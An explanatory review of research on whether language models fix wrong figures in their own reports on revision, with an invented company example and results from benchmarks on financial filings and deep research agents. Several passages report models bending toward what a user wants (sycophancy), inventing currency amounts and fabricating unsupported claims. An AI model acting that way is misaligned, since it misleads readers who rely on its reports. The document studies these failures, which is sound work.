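# Do language models correct wrong figures in their own reports when asked to revise?

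## What a revision step asks of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write market summaries, briefings, literature reviews and other reports with dozens of figures in them. After the first draft, a user or an automated pipeline often asks the model to check or improve the text. Researchers call it self-correction when a model revises its own writing. They have disagreed since 2023 about how well it works, and most of their evidence comes from maths problems and quiz questions, which each have one answer. But a report contains many figures, some derived from others, and the model has to correct the wrong ones without changing the right ones.

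This section and later ones use an invented company as an example. Its revenue was $3.5bn in 2024 and $4.2bn in 2025. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $1.3bn, or $5.2bn annualised (multiplied by four). Its market is worth $26bn a year. A model's draft report on the company says that 2025 revenue was $5.2bn, up 49%, for a market share of 20%.

| Figure | Draft | Right value | How to get it |
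|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $5.2bn | $4.2bn | the year's four quarters added up |
| Growth on 2024 | 49% | 20% | 4.2 ÷ 3.5 − 1 |
| Market share | 20% | about 16% | 4.2 ÷ 26 |

The $5.2bn is a conflated figure, which is a real number attached to the wrong company, measure, period, unit or scope. An unsupported statistic, by contrast, is a number that no source available to the writer supports, whether or not it has a citation. The next section explains how models come to write both. Here the conflation makes three figures wrong, because the growth rate and the market share are both calculated from the revenue. The calculations are correct (5.2 is 49% more than 3.5 and a fifth of 26), so a reader who checks only the draft's arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

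### The steps of a revision

To correct the draft, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error, find the right value, change every figure that depends on it, and leave the rest unchanged.

A model may notice that something in its report is wrong without finding which figure caused the problem. It might decide that 49% growth is a lot for a company of this size, lower the growth rate, and keep the revenue figure that produced it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tried, named the right step (or correctly reported no mistake) in 53% of cases, although lay annotators agreed almost perfectly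 on where the mistakes were. Models corrected mistakes well when given the true location. But when Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own guesses about where the errors were, two of them corrected fewer of their maths mistakes than they did with no hint.

Whether the model can find the right value depends on what is in its context, the text it can draw on while writing. If a source with the $4.2bn is still there, the model can look the number up. If only the quarterly figure is there, the model can't work out the annual one. The best repair is then to relabel the $5.2bn as an annualised rate and delete the growth and share figures, which no longer follow.

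The dependent statements are easiest to overlook when they use words instead of numbers. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) contains 122 editing tasks built from synthetic scientific manuscripts. Each task changes one fact, such as a dataset's size from 215 documents to 80, and labels mark which sentences must change and which must stay the same. Models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number. When sentences described the size more loosely, as in "neither tiny nor sprawling", the best of five systems updated 70.5% of them and the worst 14.8%. The company's report might well contain similar phrases, such as "revenue grew by almost half", which a search for "49%" would miss.

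Structured records pose a similar problem. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, had models build itineraries, invoices, schedules and other records in conversation, then asked for one local change. Given the full record and the conversation, six models made exactly the right set of edits in 68% to 93% of cases, and most errors were missed edits. In both experiments the request states the change, which makes the task easier than one where the model must first find the fault.

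The reviser should leave the 2024 revenue, the quarterly figure and the market size unchanged, because they are correct. The market share should change from 20% to 16%, but 20% is the correct growth rate. A reviser that fixes the growth rate first and then replaces every "20%" with "16%" will make the growth rate wrong again.

### Requests, reviewers and sycophancy

The request determines how many of these steps the model must do itself. An open revision request asks for a check or an improvement without saying what is wrong, as in "please review this report". A targeted revision request names the fault, as in "you gave the annualised fourth quarter as the year's revenue", so the model doesn't have to notice or locate it. "Check the revenue figures" narrows the search but states no fault, so it still counts as open. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction,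 calling the two kinds self-refinement and guided refinement. It reports that about 10% of 159,134 real queries to ChatGPT asked for some kind of refinement.

Revision steps also differ in who does the checking. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision by the model that wrote the text, with no outside feedback, tools or new evidence. Rereading a source already in the context counts as intrinsic, but running a new web search does not. A separate critic is any reviewer other than the session that wrote the draft: a fresh session of the same model, another model, a program or a person. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses the narrower term "cross-model" correction, which requires a different model. A fresh session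 of the same model has the same training but lacks the conversation that produced the draft, and later sections treat the effect of that difference as an empirical question.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move toward what the user seems to believe or want, whether or not it is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested and traced it partly to training on human preferences, which favour responses that match the user's views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

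Sycophancy and simple oversight can both leave the $5.2bn in place. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives three conditions for sycophancy, which help to tell them apart: a cue from the user, a shift by the model toward that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, meaning roughly independent judgement about what is true. If the user writes "check this report" and the model passes the revenue figure, the model has missed an error. If the user writes "great to see 49% growth, please tidy this up" and the model keeps a figure that it would have corrected under a neutral request, all three conditions hold.

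### When revision helps

A revision can repair errors and still leave a report no better, because it can also introduce them. Suppose a report contains N figures and a share e of them is wrong. The model detects a share d of the wrong figures (its detection rate) and repairs a share c of those it detects. It also spoils a share b of the figures that were right. The expected number of wrong figures afterwards is

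N[e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)b]

The first term counts the old errors that survive, whether the model overlooked them or replaced them with another wrong value. The second counts new errors, which can arise when the model mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one and changes it, or when it slips while rewriting the surrounding text. Revision reduces the number of errors only if e·d·c exceeds (1 − e)·b.

Suppose a report has 100 figures, of which 8% are wrong (e = 0.08). The model detects 40% of the wrong figures (d = 0.4), repairs 70% of those it detects (c = 0.7), and spoils 3% of the right ones (b = 0.03). These values are illustrative, and later sections give measured detection rates and measured damage. Of the 8 errors in the draft, the model detects 3.2 on average and repairs 2.24, which leaves 5.76. It also adds 2.76 errors by spoiling right figures, so the revised report has about 8.5 errors,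 slightly more than the draft. To break even, the model would have to spoil only about 2.4% of the right figures or detect about half of the wrong ones. If the draft had 20 errors, the same model would reduce them to about 17. If a reviewer named all 8 errors in the original draft, so that d rose to 1, about 5 errors would remain after revision, more than half of them new.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same accounting to questions with a single answer. They showed that accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the share of right answers a model keeps and the share of wrong answers it fixes, with the model's initial accuracy setting the weights. In one measurement, close to the illustrative values above, GPT-4 Turbo revised its answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It fixed 24% of its wrong answers and made 3.2% of its right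 ones wrong, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. They also found that the two rates tend to trade off. Prompts that pushed a model to criticise its answers raised the share of errors fixed but lowered the share of right answers kept.

Whether revision improves accuracy depends heavily on how accurate the first draft is. Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open models, show this most clearly. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points, because only 17% of its first answers were right and it had few to spoil. The larger model started with 89% right and lost 1.1 points, because it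 spoiled 159 answers and corrected only 122. Revising a report whose figures are mostly correct could likewise introduce more errors than it fixes.

The formula needs two cautions when applied to reports. First, multiplying d by c assumes that a model repairs only the errors it detects. This often did not hold in Li's experiment, where Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected 29% when asked to verify and fix them. A model can happen to get a maths problem right by solving it again. It is less likely to arrive at a company's annual revenue by chance, so the assumption is probably safer for reported figures, but d and c from separate tests should not simply be multiplied. Second, errors come in clusters. The expected number still holds if the rates are averages over all figures, but individual reports will vary widely around it. In the invented report,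 a model can repair three figures at once if it catches the conflation, but repairs none if it misses it. If it corrects only the revenue, two figures remain wrong and the draft becomes inconsistent.

### The early dispute

The optimistic case began with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and writing under constraints. Maths was the exception. GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in maths rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems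 without such help. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 right answers. They argued that some earlier gains in reasoning came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This prevents the model from changing any right answer, which sets b to zero in the terms above. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. One Self-Refine task required a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say "all". With a clearer prompt, the first draft covered 82% of the concepts, compared with 67% for the revised drafts in the original study, and revision then lowered coverage to 75%.

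Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks using feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, when they had large-scale training for the purpose, or when checking an answer was much easier than producing one. They thought the main difficulty was producing the feedback, since models could usually act on good feedback. Results since then have been more mixed than those of either side in the early dispute. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged over correction methods with and without outside tools. It reported a gain of about 13 points on a set of hard science questions, where models began at 19%, but a loss of 1.4 points on GSM8K, where they began at 86%. *When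 Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the most consistent gains on logic puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It did not test long-form writing. In the invented report, the growth rate is similarly easy to check once the revenue is known, but checking the revenue requires a source. Later sections cover more recent findings on errors in longer texts, and on the critics and source checks that might catch them.

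## How figures come to be conflated or unsupported

In a company's accounts, the labels that identify a number, such as its period and unit, are often separate from it, in a column heading, a footnote or a line above the table that reads "in thousands". A model can therefore copy the digits correctly but give them the wrong label, producing a conflated figure.

### Five kinds of slip

The table gives an example of each kind, with a few added details about the invented company.

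| What slipped | Source | Model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A rival's revenue was $6.1bn | The company's revenue was $6.1bn |
| Measure | Adjusted profit was $0.9bn, reported profit $0.6bn | Reported profit was $0.9bn |
| Period | Revenue in the fiscal year to June 2025 was $3.8bn | Revenue in calendar 2025 was $3.8bn |
| Scale | Revenue was 4,200,000, in thousands of dollars | Revenue was $4.2 million |
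| Scope | Revenue in the European segment grew 31% | The company's revenue grew 31% |

Adjusted profit leaves out costs that the company regards as exceptional. A fiscal year is the twelve months a company uses for its accounts, and it need not start in January. A segment is a part of the business with its own line in the accounts. The kinds of slip can overlap. The annualised fourth quarter in the previous section is a slip of both measure and period, because a run rate replaced revenue and three months stood in for twelve.

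Real models make all of these mistakes. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with questions about 43 companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One model, comparing the finances of two companies, Houston and Cadiz, attributed Houston's improved cash position and the reasons for it to Cadiz, whose cash position had deteriorated. It also mixed data from 2021 into an analysis of 2020. Another model, asked how a regional share of revenue had changed, found the correct percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years and so reported a fall as a rise.

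A model can confuse one measure with another while calculating a figure. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, hid figures in companies' annual reports and asked models to restore them from the surrounding text and tables. In one report, a property fund had bought 90% of a venture for $20.2 million, and the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. With the $20.2 million hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the shopping centre's price. But the venture had borrowed much of that price, and the fund paid only for its share of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the loan from a table in the report, subtracted it from the price, and correctly answered with 90% of the remainder.

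Sources can also use one name for different measures. *The Deep Research problem*, a 2025 essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, examines a sample table of iPhone and Android shares by country, which OpenAI published to demonstrate Deep Research, its agent for writing long reports. The figures for Japan came partly from Statcounter, which counts web traffic. Traffic measures how much people use their phones rather than how many people own each kind, and it overstates the share of people who own expensive phones because they use them more. A reviser who opened the source would find shares for iPhones and Android, and would have to know how Statcounter collects its data to see the problem.

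### How common each slip is

In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, the accounting researchers Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos measured these errors using a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. They asked a language model with no special training for the task for 26 accounting figures. Some, such as total assets, come from the main financial statements, and others, such as current income tax expense, come from the notes. The researchers supplied the reports as plain text, as HTML and as XBRL, a format that attaches machine-readable tags to each number.

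The overall error rates below come from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. The scale errors come from an earlier account by Markelevich (2025), one of the researchers. The last column is the difference between the two.

| Format | All errors | Scale errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% | 10.08% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 5.81% | 9.94% |
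| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% | 9.08% |

XBRL almost eliminated scale errors because it records amounts in plain dollars, so the model no longer had to find the note saying "in thousands". Other errors hardly changed on average. If the two accounts cover the same answers, the model still got about one figure in eleven wrong when it had the tagged data. These errors included taking the wrong figure and confusing one line item with another. Invented values were rare, at under 2% when the model had the filing.

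XBRL reduced errors more for figures from the notes than for those from the main statements. The error rate fell from 29.19% with plain text to 7.37% with XBRL for the notes, and from 16.99% to 9.46% for the main statements, so the tags may also help a model find numbers that are hard to locate. The model made more mistakes with larger companies and those with more segments, which publish more figures that a model could mistake for one another. Newer models do not always do better. When the team repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

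*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) examined which labels models get wrong when they report a number. Ten open models, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, answered 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages of a filing. The model had to give the number, the page, and an exact quotation containing the number, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine. Across the ten models, 944 answers passed this check but were wrong. Of these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, 30% came from another period or column of the correct line, and 13% were figures for something else.

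One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025. The best model in the test quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but answered −2,874 (in millions). The answer key gave the next figure in that line, 3,145. Models did best on the main statements for the current period, where they gave the right number with valid evidence 79% of the time. That rate fell to 46% for segments and 41% for numbers in running prose, which has no column headings.

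In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models, asking them to restore 2,406 figures hidden in the annual reports of 453 large US companies in the S&P 500. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%, but the open model Llama-3.3-70B restored only 37.0%. Correcting only the scale of Llama's answers would have raised its score to 57.7%. The three leading models had an advantage because the researchers kept only figures that all three had judged recoverable, but these models scored about as well on a separate set of 300 figures selected by human experts. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the results are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how often today's best models make them.

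Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more as the reasoning gets harder. The human-selected set supports this for GPT-4.1, which restored 94% of the figures it could look up directly, 88% of those that required comparing one measure across periods or categories, and 73% of those that required combining two measures. The pattern is less regular in the larger set. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on both kinds of simple calculation than on direct lookups, and the most complex class contained only ten figures.

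### Misread tables and missing passages

Some wrong figures arise when models read tables. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines data referencing errors, in which a model understands a table's layout but uses its contents wrongly. The model may give a value that does not match the table (an incorrect citation) or leave out part of what the question needs (omitted information). In a business report, it might take the 2025 figure from the neighbouring 2024 column, or leave one quarter out of an annual total.

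To count these errors, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7 compare each answer and its reasoning with the table. They gave it the correct final answer to help, and found by manual inspection that about 93% of its judgements were right. On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of answers with at least one data referencing error ranged from 6% for gpt-oss-20b to 46% for Llama 4 Scout. The rate also depended on the material. Qwen3-8B made such errors in 14% of its answers about Wikipedia tables but 34% of its answers on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports.

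Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to dense tables with many similar rows and columns, which make it hard to pick out the right cell. The high error rate on financial reports fits this explanation, since their tables often repeat the same items for several periods side by side. Changing the table's format made little difference. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. The models that reason at length before answering still made these errors, and after misreading a value, they often repeated it instead of going back to the table.

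Qwen3-8B still reached the right final answer in 57% of its FinQA responses that contained a data referencing error, so a test that checks only final answers would miss those errors. They matter more in a report than in a quiz, because the intermediate figures may appear in the text, where readers can quote them or use them in their own calculations.

A model can also go wrong because it never receives the right passage. Systems that answer questions from a large collection of documents usually search the collection and pass only a few extracts to the model. Jiang and colleagues tested this step on some 15,000 extracts from company filings. For questions that followed one company over several years, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94% of the time, compared with 75% for a search that matched meaning instead of exact words. Passages about the same subject in successive annual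 reports have nearly the same meaning, and the year may be the main difference between them. For questions that compared companies, the search missed at least one of the companies in 58% of cases, so the model had to make the comparison without the evidence it needed.

Comparisons caused more errors than single facts, even when the right passages were supplied. The table, calculated from the counts in *Fin-RATE*, shows how often answers from GPT-5 with web search and from human experts contained a factual error or contradiction. It excludes answers that were correct but incomplete.

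| Task | GPT-5 with web search | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one passage | 15% | 0.7% |
| Comparing companies | 29% | 2.5% |
| Following one company over several years | 24% | 1.6% |

The researchers also sorted the errors of all 17 models into 13 types. Models mistook one company for another in 3,964 more cases on the comparison questions than on the single-passage questions. Mismatched periods were most common on questions that covered several years, but they made up only 5% of errors there, while 35% came from misunderstanding the question, often by listing each year's results when asked for a trend. These counts are rough because three language models assigned the error types, and a type counted if any one of them chose it, which tends to inflate the totals.

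### Numbers without a source

An unsupported statistic has a different origin. The model needs a number to complete a sentence, has none, and writes one anyway.

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that training a model on financial writing made it invent sums of money. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus 2,500 more on financial knowledge and calculation. The original model and both copies then summarised 240 short financial texts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries had to be invented. The original model added one in 0.8% of these cases, the first copy in 96.7% and the second in 90.0%.

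Half of the second copy's summaries contained the same invented figure, "USD 1011 million", whatever company they described. Given a passage stating that a company's data centre revenue had grown 142%, with no dollar amounts, the first copy reported revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13%. Practice at calculation had not taught the models when to leave a number out. Li and Liu's explanation is that the trained models had learned that financial summaries usually contain revenue, growth and cash flow, and filled in these items from memory when the source lacked them.

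The experiment used one small, older model, and its detector sometimes flagged amounts that a summary had copied faithfully from the source, so the results for texts without amounts are more reliable. Across all 240 texts, the second copy's rate of invented currency amounts is 90.8% in the tables but 98% in the abstract. The rates are weak evidence about today's large models, but the mechanism could affect any model that has learned in training that a certain kind of document contains certain kinds of numbers.

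Li and Liu also sorted invented figures by how hard they are to detect:

- Overt inventions have a currency sign or code, as in "USD 1.3 billion", so a simple text search can pick them out for checking.
- Covert but explicit ones are bare quantities such as "3.3 billion", which a checker has to extract and compare with the source.
- Covert and implicit ones contain no amount, as in "maintained stable debt levels", and a checker has to understand the sentence to see that it makes a claim about quantities.

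Conflated figures do not fit on this scale, because the test at each level is whether the source contains the value or claim, and the source does contain a conflated figure. An invented number can look just as credible, but checking the source tends to expose it. Someone who looks up a conflated figure will find it in a real table, often in the right row, and the citation may lead to the right document. All 944 wrong answers in Nandula's count came with a genuine quotation that contained the answer's digits.

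A conflated figure is also likely to be about the right size, because last year's revenue is usually close to this year's, and adjusted profit is usually close to reported profit. Scale errors are the exception. Revenue of $4.2 million would look odd for a company in a $26 billion market, unless the model had misread every figure in the table in the same way. This ranking of plausibility is inferred from the checks that each kind of error can pass, since the experiments measured errors but not whether readers believed them.

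Whether a model conflates figures or invents them seems to depend partly on the text it is given. In 125 of Nandula's questions, the requested figure was on none of the three pages, and the correct response was "not found". The ten models failed to give that response in 82 of 1,250 cases, and in 73 of those they gave a number with an exact quotation from one of the pages. When they failed, then, they usually took a real number from the filing. The summaries in Li and Liu's experiment contained no amounts to copy, and the trained models made them up.

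### Errors in long research reports

A deep research agent has more opportunities for both kinds of error, because it searches many times, takes notes along the way and writes its report from what it has collected. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the whole process for six agents, breaking it down into single claims and single planned steps. Three of their categories matter here:

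- Fabrication is a claim that nothing in the agent's recorded research supports.
- Misattribution is a claim whose cited source does not support it, although another document that the agent retrieved does.
- Propagation is a planned step that builds on an earlier false or unsupported claim.

These categories do not separate conflated figures from invented ones. If a source gives $5.2bn as an annualised rate and the agent reports it as the year's revenue, no document supports the claim, so it counts as a fabrication even though the number appears in the source. A misattributed figure may be correct and need only a different citation.

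| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Steps built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers took 75 of their 100 questions from existing collections where two other agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The comparison between agents is more informative. Four of the six had a combined rate of fabrication and misattribution between 22% and 23%, but the proportion of each error varied. OpenAI's agent cited the wrong source least often but fabricated more than most, while Perplexity's fabricated least.

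Some fabrications arise when an agent fails to recognise that a question has no answer. Gemini's agent recognised none of the unanswerable questions, Grok's recognised only 8%, OpenAI's 28% and Perplexity's 32%. The agents from Qwen and Salesforce recognised 72% and 80%, but neither got any of the 25 comparable answerable questions right, so their higher rates were mostly due to a general reluctance to answer.

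Propagation was rare by this measure, which covers only the agent's planned steps and not figures calculated from other figures. Errors that led to others tended to occur early. In the runs by Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these errors occurred in the first third of the work. An agent that had mistaken the invented company's run rate for its revenue might then search for the causes of 49% growth, and would probably find articles that seemed to explain it. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used documents from early searches more than those from later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant. A later document with the correct annual figure might therefore have little effect.

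Invented references have appeared in published reports by Deloitte, a large consultancy. In October 2025 its Australian firm agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a review of the country's welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, but it did not change the recommendations. The following month *The Independent*, a Canadian news site, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador cited papers that did not exist. Readers could find these errors by searching for the cited works, but they would not find a wrong year's figure taken from a real work this way.

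## Whether a model finds its own errors when told only to revise

People who ask a model to check a report often don't know which figures are wrong, or whether any are, so the model has to find the errors itself. In experiments on exam questions, essays and maths, many models hardly improved their answers when asked only to revise them, but improved them greatly when told what was missing.

### Revising with and without feedback

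Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of request using RefineBench, a set of 1,000 problems in 11 domains. About a third are maths problems, and the rest include essay questions from South Korean universities and law questions from the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions on what a good answer contains. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then edited those drafts. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems.

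Each of 34 models wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times, for a maximum of five turns. Under the open request, the model received no feedback and decided when to stop. Under the guided request, it received the checklist items that its previous answer had failed. GPT-4.1 graded every version, and an answer passed only if it met every item. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

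| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 (the scores in the table are rounded). Across all the models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 points, for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, to a gain of 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. The strict pass mark also leaves some progress uncounted, because an answer that goes from four faults to one still fails.

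Two further tests suggest that the main difficulty was knowing what to fix. In one, the researchers gave two models the full checklist as criteria, with no feedback on their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems by the fifth turn, and Llama-3.1-70B passed 48.2%, up from 4.6% without the criteria. For both models, providing the criteria closed about two thirds of the gap between open and guided revision.

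In the other test, models received feedback on only half of the checklist items. They fixed most of the items the feedback covered but still struggled with the rest. Similarly, if a user points out one wrong figure in a report, a model might correct it but miss an unrelated error elsewhere.

Extra turns and longer reasoning helped little. Models that kept revising for longer tended to score lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it had more room to reason, but it gained little from one turn to the next. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn. In one example, the model spent the third turn confirming that its earlier solution was consistent and complete, and did not try another approach.

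A real critic could rarely give feedback as good as the guided request did. Most of the checklist items came from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution. The grader also used the same items to score the answers, so the feedback never pointed out a fault that didn't affect the score. The 98.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 is therefore an upper bound on what a critic without the reference answer could achieve on these problems.

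### Detecting, locating and repairing

RefineBench scores only the result of a revision, so a model that misses a fault gets the same score as one that finds it but can't repair it. Li tested finding and repairing faults separately, using 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K. Three models solved the problems and then went back to their own wrong solutions. They judged whether each solution was right, tried to repair it when asked to verify it, and tried again with their own guess at the faulty step as a hint. In a final test, they could rework the solution for up to three rounds.

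| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired, no hint | Repaired, own hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Detection rates ranged from 10% to 82%, but every solution in this test was wrong, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. Without a false alarm rate for correct solutions, we cannot tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was good at spotting errors or just inclined to report them. The high repair rates over three rounds also call for caution, because the models revised only wrong solutions and had no chance to make a correct one wrong.

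The two weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more slips in calculation. The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-Chat repaired only five of 30 solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and the experiment gives reasons to doubt that they could. If the explanation is right, revision is less likely to fix conflated figures, because they come from misunderstanding what a number refers to, not from faulty arithmetic.

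Hints lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat made eight repairs with hints and five without, although Li concludes that hints hurt all the models. The results for the two weaker models seem to conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models could correct their reasoning when told where the mistake was.

Tyen and colleagues tested repair with PaLM 2, an older Google model. They kept the steps before the first mistake, discarded the rest, and had the model retry the faulty step up to eight times until it wrote something different, then complete the solution from there. When they used the true location of the first mistake, the model corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they used a randomly chosen location, it corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong,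 and some of the improvement came from just trying again.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is the quality of the hints. Tyen and colleagues gave models the true locations of the errors, whereas Li's models used their own guesses. When Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate hints, the location had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time on most tasks for revision to do more good than harm. GPT-4 scored 53% in their mistake-finding test, below that range. Li does not report how often the models' guesses were right.

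Another difference between the two experiments is that PaLM 2 no longer saw its mistake when it tried again, while Li's models saw the whole faulty solution and may have followed it. The models and tasks also differed. The results suggest deleting a doubtful sentence in a report and rewriting it from the source instead of asking the model to fix it in place, but neither experiment tested this on prose.

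Models can also miss errors for reasons other than being unable to solve the problem. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the mistakes in students' solutions even when they could see a correct solution.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Open requests to revise work better when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In 2026, Stav and colleagues had five models revise their answers in several kinds of task. Revision helped most on logic puzzles, in which the model must find true and false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

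| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after | Expert questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (puzzles), Gemini 2.5 Pro (questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

When revising, the models also rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one on the puzzles. None did so on more than 2.1% of them, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 13.3% of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions.

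In a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more when answers were easier to verify. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task's ease of verification, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain from revision. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 points on time arithmetic but fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where the model has little to check its choice against.

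The puzzle prompt included instructions to go through the clauses one by one and decide whether each was satisfied, with a description of how to do so. A typical user's request, such as "Please review this report", gives the model less help because it contains no such procedure. A user could write one for checking a report's arithmetic, but not for checking the meaning of its figures unless the sources are available.

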